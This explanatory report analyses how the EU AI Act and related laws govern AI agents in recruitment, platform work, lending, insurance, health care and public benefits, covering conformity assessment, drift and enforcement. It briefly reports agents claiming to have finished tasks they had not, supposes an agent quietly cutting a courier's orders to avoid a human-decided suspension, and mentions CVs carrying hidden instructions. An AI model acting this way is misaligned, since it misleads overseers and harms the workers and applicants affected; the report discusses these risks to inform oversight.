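An agent can also do the same harm gradually, without proposing a suspension, by offering the courier fewer orders each day until there are none. No single withheld order is a suspension, but the Directive also requires a human decision for anything "of equivalent detriment", and forty withheld orders in a row should qualify. The platform would notice only if it monitored the total number of withheld orders, so it should set a limit at which the agent has to refer the case to a manager.

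### Which countries have implemented the Directive?

According to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the Directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met parts of the Directive.

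Germany is among the countries that are late. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, was still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn. The Bundesrat also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly instead of through subcontractors. This would make it clearer who has to explain an agent's decision, since a subcontractor may be a courier's employer on paper while the platform's software assigns the work.

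The delay matters because a directive, unlike the AI Act, does not bind private companies until national law implements it. A courier in Berlin cannot rely on the Directive alone to challenge a suspension by a private platform, though German courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission has urged member states to implement the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively".

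The AI Act will close part of this gap in December 2027. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission interprets the employment uses in Annex III as covering freelancers and platform workers, whatever their contracts say. One example is a website that ranks self-employed tradespeople for its customers. But an agent that only tells couriers where demand will be high is not high-risk if they can ignore its advice without being penalised or having that choice recorded. The Directive's transparency rules could still apply to that agent if it tracked where the couriers went.

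### Finance: which duties do existing rules replace?

EU law already requires banks and insurers to have internal controls, clear responsibilities and records that their supervisors can inspect. The AI Act accepts these rules in place of some of its own:

| Duty under the AI Act | What changes for a bank or insurer |
|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Following the financial rules on internal governance is enough, except for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents |
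| Keeping technical documentation (Article 18) | It keeps the documents with its other regulatory records, but still has to write them |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | It keeps them with the same records |
| Monitoring the system in use (Article 26) | Following the internal governance rules is enough |
| Data and bias, human oversight, accuracy (Articles 10, 14 and 15) | Nothing |

The relief in Articles 17 to 19 applies only to providers that are financial institutions. A software firm that sells a lending agent to banks must meet those articles in full, and so must a shop that builds an agent to offer credit but is not subject to the financial governance rules. A bank that builds its own agent therefore has slightly less to do under the Act than a software firm that sells one.

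The Act accepts compliance with financial rules in place of its own monitoring duty, but those rules mainly protect the institution and its customers' money. A bank soon finds out when a borrower fails to repay, but never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A lending agent could therefore pass the bank's normal checks while wrongly rejecting reliable borrowers from one group. Since the bank still has to report risks to fundamental rights, it should compare refusal rates between groups as well as losses.

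The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, compared the Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. For 2026 and 2027, it planned to promote a common approach among supervisors. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the annex to the EBA's letter to the Commission lists overlapping banking duties for which the Act gives no relief. A bank can reuse much of its existing work for these duties but has to show separately that it meets the Act.

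Even if two laws don't contradict each other, banks may not comply with either. The European Central Bank found only a few firms that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*.

### A loan agent

Suppose a bank's agent handles an application for a €12,000 car loan. It collects payslips and bank statements, checks them for forgery, queries a credit agency and proposes a refusal to a loan officer, who makes the decision. The agent is high-risk because it assesses whether the applicant can repay. The exception for fraud detection does not apply, because checking for forgery is not the agent's main purpose. Pricing insurance that repays the loan if the borrower dies would be a second high-risk use, because the European Commission counts such policies as life insurance.

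The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, affects this agent sooner than the AI Act does. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review by a person. The consumer has these rights even if a loan officer made the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably add little for these borrowers.

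The Directive also limits which tools the agent may use. A lender must not use social networks as a source of information about creditworthiness, so the bank should block the agent from searching them. The assessment also must not use special categories of personal data. This is difficult to ensure when the agent reads bank statements, which can show a union subscription, a donation to a mosque or a payment to a cancer clinic. The bank could have ordinary software extract income and regular expenses and pass only those figures to the language model.

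Neither law deals well with what can happen before the decision. The test by Toles and colleagues suggests that an agent may flag transfers from people with non-English names. If the loan agent did this and then requested three more documents, some applicants would give up. The bank would have refused none of them, so it would have no decision to explain. The bank should therefore count abandoned applications and document requests by group, as well as refusals.

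The Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons, even in their business dealings. But in the draft's next example, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A plumber without a company is personally liable for the business's debts, so being refused credit affects the plumber whichever data the system uses. Banks should be cautious about relying on this example, particularly because many sole traders use the same account for business and personal spending.

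### Insurance claims

The *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, covers insurers' AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the AI Act, including agents that price car insurance. It explains how existing insurance law applies to matters such as fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight, but creates no new duties.

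An agent that handles health insurance claims would fall outside Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, if the final guidelines keep the draft's approach. The European Commission reasons that checking whether a policy covers an operation is different from assessing a customer's risk. This follows the Act's wording, which mentions only "risk assessment and pricing". But a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for surgery may suffer more than one whose premium rises by €10. Until the list changes, that patient has to rely on insurance law, the contract and the GDPR.

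### Health care: three agents and one patient

When a patient messages a hospital about chest pain, the duties under the EU AI Act depend on what kind of AI agent answers.

An agent that only books medical appointments is not high-risk. It must disclose that it is an AI, and it should be designed to direct anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency number. If it asks how bad the pain is to decide who gets the earliest slot, it is doing more than administration.

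An agent that sorts emergency messages by urgency is high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for it start in December 2027. The European Commission suggests reading "emergency calls" as including text and video messages. One of its examples is a system that identifies life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts the call-taker, who decides whether to prioritise them. Another is a chatbot that judges how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help.

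An agent that suggests a diagnosis is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for that purpose. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. This assessment requirement also makes the agent high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. According to *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, a device's class helps to decide whether it is high-risk under the Act, but being high-risk does not raise its class. The manufacturer can prepare one set of technical documentation for both laws. The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, so its dates are no longer reliable.

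The Act gives patients the fewest rights when they deal with the agent that has the most medical responsibility. The duty to notify people about a high-risk system, the right to an explanation in Article 86 and the fundamental rights impact assessment apply only to Annex III systems. If the diagnostic agent wrongly attributes the chest pain to indigestion, the patient has to rely on the GDPR and national medical law, which normally requires doctors to inform patients about their treatment. The rules for AI in devices also start eight months later than those for Annex III systems.

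### When is triage a medical device?

In the European Commission's draft, a system that sets the order of patients in an emergency department comes under Annex III if it performs no clinical assessment. A useful system of this kind is hard to imagine, because even putting chest pain ahead of a sprained ankle requires a simple clinical judgement. Many triage agents will therefore probably also be medical devices.

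The draft is unclear about whether both sets of rules then apply. Paragraph 331 says that such a device is "also" high-risk under Article 6(1), which suggests that they do. But it adds that Annex III applies if Article 6(1) does not, which suggests that only one set applies. The answer determines whether the rules start in 2027 or 2028 and whether patients can use Article 86. Article 6(2) supports applying both, since it makes Annex III systems high-risk "in addition to" those under Article 6(1). A hospital buying a triage agent should plan for December 2027.

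### What may change for medical devices

The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the meaning of "safety component". This makes little difference to a diagnostic agent, because an agent that is itself a medical device is covered whether or not it has a safety function. The change could help the maker of a scanner whose software only shortens waiting times between patients.

A change described in recital 5 of the European Union's Omnibus could matter more. Where product law gives equivalent protection, the Commission can limit particular duties under the Act through a delegated act that must specify the products and duties concerned. Device law already requires risk management and monitoring after release, so the Act's duties in these areas are plausible candidates. It deals much less with whether training data represent the patients, so a limit on Article 10 would be harder to justify.

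In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of medical device law that would go further by moving devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which includes cars and aircraft. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, so the Commission has to build them into the law for each product. The revision had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

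Manufacturers would then have one set of rules to follow instead of two, which is a reasonable aim. The risk is a gap between the move and the new device rules. Hospitals' duties are also easy to overlook, because Article 26 of the Act would no longer apply to these devices. Device law mostly regulates manufacturers and barely addresses whether doctors have time to question an agent's diagnosis. Legislators should make sure that another law covers hospitals' duties before they accept the move.

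### Public services: registering the use of an agent

Article 49(3) requires a public authority to register its use of a high-risk Annex III system in the EU database before that use begins, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The same duty applies to a private company acting on an authority's behalf, but not to a supermarket that uses the recruitment agent. The entry names the authority, links to the provider's entry and summarises the fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection impact assessment.

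From December 2027, someone claiming housing benefit could look up whether the council uses an agent and what risks the council expected. The entry would not show how many claims the agent got wrong. The council would not have to register an assistant exempt under Article 6(3). Police and migration authorities register in a section that the public cannot see.

### Public services: the duty to give reasons

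Administrative law in most member states requires an authority to give reasons when it refuses someone a benefit. In Germany, a written decision on social benefits must state the main facts and legal grounds, under section 35 of Book X of the Social Code. Under these rules, unlike under Article 86 of the AI Act, the claimant normally gets the reasons with the decision without having to ask, the duty applies whatever software the authority used, and a court can annul a decision if the reasons are inadequate. National rules do let authorities correct some faults later.

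French law requires an authority to tell people when it based an individual decision on algorithmic processing. If they ask, it must explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and how it weighted those data in their case. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that an authority may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An agent that keeps notes on past claims and applies them to new ones comes close to revising its own rules. A French authority would be wise to switch off that memory or have an official approve every note.

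Suppose a council's AI agent assesses a claim for housing benefit, for which the income limit is €1,400 a month. The agent queries the tax register, finds wages of €1,250 a month and a single back payment of €600, and averages the income over three months. This gives €1,450 a month, so the agent drafts a refusal, which a case handler signs. But the benefit rules exclude one-off payments, so the claimant's counted income is €1,250, below the limit.

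"Our system found that you are not eligible" would not be a lawful reason in most countries, because it gives neither a fact nor a rule. "Your income of €1,450 exceeds the limit of €1,400" is much better, but the claimant may not realise where the extra €200 came from. The council should also show that it added a payment of €600 to wages of €3,750 and divided the total by three, so that the claimant or an adviser could spot the mistake.

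The agent should build its reasons for a decision from the figures and rules it used. A justification that a language model writes afterwards may not reflect how the result was reached. A safer design calculates income with ordinary software and links each figure to its source and each rule to a provision of the law, so that the case handler can check the decision itself as well as its wording.

Annex III covers fewer decisions than administrative law does. The European Commission does not count tax remission as an essential public benefit, so an agent that assesses applications for it would not be high-risk under that heading. The tax office would still have to give reasons for a refusal. Administrative law already applies to such decisions and is the main protection for applicants.

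### The sectors compared

| Agent | High-risk under the AI Act? | What other law changes | Does that law apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent | Yes, from December 2027 | The works council may have to agree or give its opinion | Yes, depending on the country |
| Courier management | Yes, from December 2027 | A person must decide on suspensions and give written reasons | Only where national law provides for it |
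| Loan decisions | Yes, from December 2027 | Financial rules replace some duties; borrowers can demand an explanation and a review | Yes, although the borrower's rights depend on national law |
| Health insurance claims | No, according to the draft guidelines | Insurance law requires sound governance | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Yes, from August 2028 | An outside body must assess the device; the Commission may limit some AI Act duties | Device law does; no limits until the Commission adopts them |
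| Sorting emergency calls | Yes, from December 2027 | Device law also applies if the agent assesses patients clinically | Yes |
| Booking medical appointments | No | Little | Not applicable |
| Housing benefit | Yes, from December 2027 | The authority must give reasons for a refusal | Yes |

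## How is compliance shown and enforced, and does it last when an agent changes?

Most companies that sell a high-risk agent will check its compliance themselves. The software firm can release the recruitment agent without an authority's approval or a test by an outside body. The firm assesses the agent, declares that it complies, and answers for that declaration if an authority later investigates. The EU developed this method for products such as toys and lifts, which change little after they leave the factory. But an agent may behave differently a month after its release, and it is not always clear whether the first assessment still counts.

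### The provider's route to market

The provider of an Annex III system has five main tasks:

1. It sets up a *quality management system* under Article 17, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and changes to the system.
2. It carries out the *conformity assessment*, which demonstrates that the system meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and adds the CE marking, which can be digital.
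4. It registers itself and the system in the EU database.
5. After release, it monitors the system, corrects faults and reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

The firm alone carries out the recruitment agent's conformity assessment, following Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the agent meets the requirements, and checks that the agent's design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. If the documentation commits the firm to a bias test before every update, for example, the firm has to confirm that it runs one. A CE marking on a hiring agent will therefore mean that its maker considers it compliant, although many employers will probably take it for official approval.

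The same procedure applies to agents for credit, insurance, education and public benefits. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by an outside body, and their providers can generally avoid this by applying harmonised standards in full. Under Article 43(3), as amended by the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a system that falls under both medical device law and Annex III, such as a triage agent that is a medical device, follows the device procedure. This supports the view that both sets of rules can apply to one system.

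Recital 125 justifies self-assessment, at least for an initial phase, on the grounds that outside certifiers have limited experience with this kind of risk. That is reasonable for now, and an outside certificate would soon be outdated if the firm replaced its language model twice a year. But the firm profits from passing its own product, so self-assessment protects applicants only if authorities check some of the results.

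Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The firm will need the employer's help, because its own logs do not show which rejected applicants complained or whom the employer hired. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules start.

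Like the right to an explanation, the articles on conformity assessment and monitoring have formally applied since August 2026 but still have little practical effect.

### What can providers rely on while standards are missing?

One harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is now in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal. A firm that follows it is now presumed to meet the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers.

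That presumption does not extend to the agent's accuracy or fairness. According to Nannini and colleagues, EN 18286 requires a provider to identify every requirement that applies to its system and choose a method for meeting each one. The other standards are supposed to supply those methods, but they are unfinished. The draft on risk management alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration under review in early 2026.

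EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to listing in the Official Journal. At that pace, another standard would have to be adopted by the end of August 2027 to be listed before the high-risk rules start, and the firm would have almost no time to apply it. In its notice *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, asks for more openness in how the standards bodies work. This matters because their committees will largely decide what terms such as "appropriate accuracy" mean in practice.

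Until more standards are listed, the firm has to show compliance directly and can use draft standards only for planning. Under Article 41, the Commission can also adopt *common specifications*, its own technical rules with the same legal effect as a listed standard.

A high-risk system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also deemed to meet the matching cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. But Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent offered purely as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

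Sellers will also advertise certificates to employers for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, but the standard gives no presumption of compliance with the Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that it covers risks to the organisation itself, whereas EN 18286 covers risks to people outside it. A firm could manage its own legal and financial risks well and still sell an agent that wrongly rejects older applicants.

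### When does a change require a new assessment?

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The agent must still meet the requirements after a planned change.

The word "affected" in the Article 3(23) definition is vague. A change that makes the agent more accurate affects its compliance in one sense, but there is little reason to discourage it. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A practical test would be whether the evidence in the technical documentation still describes the agent. If the firm measured error rates on the old version and has no reason to expect the same rates now, it should assume the change affects compliance.

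Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Changes to other systems fall under the looser wording in the definition of substantial modification, "foreseen or planned".

The difference matters when the firm plans to adopt a new language model every six months, because it cannot know how a model that does not exist yet will rank CVs. Its plan is more convincing if it sets the tests that each new model must pass. Suppose the plan requires a selection rate ratio of at least 0.90 between women and men on a set of test CVs. A model that scores 0.94 would be within the plan, but one that scores 0.84 would be outside it, however well it performed otherwise. An authority might still object that nobody can foresee how an unknown model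 will behave. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the point.

The Commission's *Blue Guide*, which is older guidance on EU product law, is less helpful. Nannini and colleagues describe its three-part test for when a software change creates a new product. The change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it must change or increase the risk, and someone must then supply the modified product or put it into service. They consider it unclear whether the third part fits an agent that changes while the same customer keeps using it. Article 43(4) largely removes that doubt, because it requires a new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current deployer. Their stronger objection is that the test assumes a single event, such as an update, while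 an agent may change a little every day.

### Five changes to the recruitment agent

| Change | Probably no new assessment | Probably a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | A planned replacement that passes tests set in advance | An unplanned switch to a cheaper model from another company |
| New tool | A different calendar service with the same functions | A service that scores recorded interviews |
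| Edited prompt | "Keep emails under 100 words" | "Give more weight to recent experience" |
| Accumulated memory | Notes on office addresses and interview times | Notes on the kinds of applicant an employer rejected |
| Drift that nobody ordered | Variation within the range the firm tested | A lasting, unplanned change in the agent that alters who reaches the shortlist |

Replacing an agent's language model can alter every judgement the agent makes, so the firm should rerun its full set of tests. Fine-tuning the existing model can have the same effect. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That threshold doesn't show whether the agent has changed substantially, because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may be enough to change a ranking.

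When an agent's tools change, their function matters more than their brand. Nannini and colleagues do not regard an agent's choice of a tool from a documented list as a modification, provided that the firm tested and assessed this behaviour beforehand. If the agent can find new tools in an online directory, the firm has not assessed the tools the agent will use. Even a replacement with the same function needs testing if the evaluation uses its output. For example, a better text-extraction service might correctly read two-column CVs that the old one garbled, and so change the shortlist.

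A short prompt edit can have a large effect. Adding six words about recent experience to the agent's standing instructions could disadvantage people returning from parental leave more than switching to a new model would. The firm should therefore number each version of the instructions and repeat the ranking tests after any edit that could affect how the agent evaluates people. An employer that rewrites the firm's instructions may be modifying the agent, and could become its provider under the Act.

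Memory is harder to assess because it develops separately for each customer. If 300 employers use the agent for a year, the firm may end up with 300 versions that rank the same CV differently, all sold under one declaration of conformity. Treating memory as learning would let the firm use the allowance for pre-determined changes. To qualify, the firm would have to decide in advance what the agent may remember, for how long, and how to reset it, and a general statement that the agent improves with use would not be enough.

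When an agent's results drift, the firm first has to establish whether the agent or its surroundings changed. Suppose more applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs, and the agent prefers such CVs. The shortlist changes although the agent has not. This is probably not "a change to an AI system", so it would not count as a substantial modification, but the firm would still have to notice the problem and correct it. If the model company updates its model without warning, the agent has changed. The definition of substantial modification does not depend on who made the change, so the firm cannot ignore an update just because it did not ask for it.

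### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently comply depends on four premises.

| Premise | Type |
|---|---|
| A high-risk system must keep meeting the requirements after release | Legal |
| The provider must be able to demonstrate that it does | Legal |
| An agent's behaviour can move beyond what the provider tested, for example through memory or new combinations of tools | Technical |
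| Without saved and replayable records of the agent's state, the provider cannot distinguish such a shift from normal random variation | Technical |

The paper's legal premises are sound. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and the monitoring under Article 72 must let the provider evaluate whether the system continues to comply. However, the paper is wrong to describe the requirements as "already binding", since for Annex III systems they start in December 2027.

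Some evidence supports the third premise. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured three kinds of drift in groups of agents and found that performance did not decline in a straight line. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Neither the study nor the tests show how often or how far a hiring agent drifts.

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, and a provider could try three replies.

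The firm could *fix the version* by keeping one dated version of the language model, freezing the prompts and tools, and erasing the agent's memory after each vacancy. This removes most causes of drift inside the agent, but it does not stop search results from changing. It also works only while the model company keeps the old version available.

It could *limit the tools* the agent can use. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits in the software connection, because a model may not follow a prompt that forbids something. An agent with read-only access to applications cannot delete any, whatever its model does. But it can still start ranking older applicants lower, so limiting its tools reduces the damage from drift more than the drift itself.

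The firm could *test repeatedly*, which does not require replaying any past run. Suppose it gives the agent 2,000 fresh test CVs every month, and the agent normally shortlists 10 per cent. Chance alone would usually put the number shortlisted between 174 and 226, so a result of 260 would reveal a shift. Small groups are harder to monitor. If 100 of the CVs are from people over 60, the normal range is about 4 to 16, and their chance of being shortlisted could fall by half without the test detecting it.

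Using the same CVs each month would reduce the random variation, and the firm could add more CVs from older applicants. It would also have to run the tests with the memories of real customers, because a clean copy of the agent would not contain the notes that caused the drift. A firm that tracks 20 measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, should expect about one false alarm a month.

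Together, these replies should be enough for a recruitment agent with a fixed model, a short list of tools and limited memory. The firm could not explain every change in a score, but the Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy and traceability. The argument does hold for an agent that chooses its own tools, keeps permanent memories and leaves no record of either, because the provider would have no basis for claiming that the agent is still the one it assessed.

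Nannini and colleagues do not reject agents altogether. They want providers to keep the saved versions and baseline comparisons that Smith recommends, set thresholds for reassessment, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. They are more pessimistic about groups of agents, for which they believe adequate ways to measure drift do not yet exist.

### What happens to agents already on the market?

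The grace period in Article 111(2) exempts Annex III systems released before 2 December 2027 from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's Omnibus, the release date is the date when the first system of the same "type and model" was sold. If the firm sells the agent to one employer in November 2027, it can probably keep selling the same version to new customers for years without a conformity assessment. The exemption covers all operators, so those employers would also be exempt from deployers' duties.

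Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. Applicants to a city council would therefore be protected from that date, but applicants to a supermarket might not be.

An agent that changes constantly should lose this exemption quickly, but it is difficult to say when. Recital 177 treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Whether a modification is substantial depends partly on what the provider planned in the first conformity assessment, which an older agent never had. On a strict reading, no change to such an agent could have been planned in the required way, so any change that affects compliance would end the exemption. A more lenient authority might accept a plan that the provider wrote before December 2027.

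The firm might also edit the prompts every week without making any single significant change, yet have a very different agent after a year. The Act does not specify whether to add these changes together. Authorities should compare the current agent with the version on sale just before the start date, since otherwise a firm could avoid the rules by updating in small steps. The firm should keep that version's prompts, tool list and test results so that it can make the comparison.

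Replacing the language model would probably end the exemption. Adding notes to the agent's memory might not, because the notes change its behaviour but arguably not its *design*. In that case, some of the least predictable agents would remain exempt from the rules.

The exemption also gives firms a reason not to fix their products. If the firm discovers in 2028 that its agent marks down applicants for career breaks, a thorough repair could make all the high-risk duties apply. Equality law and the GDPR still apply to the old version, so leaving the fault alone would also be risky. But the legislators could have avoided this incentive by exempting corrections that only reduce bias.

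### Who enforces the rules?

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, including the recruitment agent. For banks and insurers, the authority is normally their financial supervisor. An authority can demand documentation and data, carry out checks remotely and, as a last resort, obtain source code. If it finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. Withdrawal is easy for an online agent, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. Under Article 82, an authority can act against a risky system even if the system complies with the Act.

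If OpenAI sold its own hiring agent built on a GPT model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead, because the same company would have developed both the model and the system. This rule has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or certain financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. LinkedIn is one of those platforms, so the AI Office would supervise a hiring agent built into it, whoever made the model.

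The European Union's Omnibus gives the AI Office powers over these systems. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day.

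A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the applicant to a decision on it. Equality bodies may be more useful because they can look for patterns across many complaints. Under the amended Article 77, they get the provider's documents through the market surveillance authority rather than directly, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

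If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, so an applicant who complains to the wrong authority could wait months before an investigation begins.

### How large are the fines?

Article 99 sets maximum fines as a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies.

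| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk duties of providers and deployers; disclosure duties under Article 50; duties to share information under Article 25(2) and (4) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

A supermarket chain with turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for ignoring its duties as a deployer. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. If the software firm has 150 staff and turnover of €40 million, it can be fined up to €1.2 million for breaching the high-risk duties. The Omnibus extended this lower maximum to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. For a firm with 400 staff and turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from €15 million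 to €3.6 million. Actual fines also depend on factors such as how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated.

The second row omits the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation, two duties that matter to affected people. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches of these duties, and those penalties may vary considerably. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises up to the same maximum for breaching any provision that applies to them. Each member state also decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so a city council that uses the recruitment agent might face no fine.

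None of this money goes to applicants, and the Act gives them no right to compensation. They would have to sue under equality law or the GDPR. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software released after 9 December 2026. It mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would rarely help someone who lost a job opportunity.

### Enforcement concerning agents so far

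The high-risk duties cannot have led to fines yet, because they do not apply until December 2027. An authority acting against a hiring agent today would have to rely on the prohibitions, the disclosure duties or other laws such as the GDPR. An agent that writes to applicants without disclosing that it is an AI already exposes its provider to a fine under Article 50.

Data protection authorities have begun with guidance and warnings. In February 2026, the Dutch authority warned that organisations remain fully accountable for autonomous agents to which they give broad access. The same month, Spain's authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents and the GDPR, which Nannini and colleagues describe as the first from an EU supervisory authority to focus on how agents are built. The guidance calls for keeping an agent's memories of different users and tasks separate, with strict limits on how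 long they are kept.

The Spanish authority also advises against letting an agent process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect people, all without human oversight. The recruitment agent does all three if it reads CVs that could contain hidden instructions, can access other applicants' files and sends rejections by itself. A simple way to follow that advice would be to require a recruiter to check each batch of rejections before the agent sends it.
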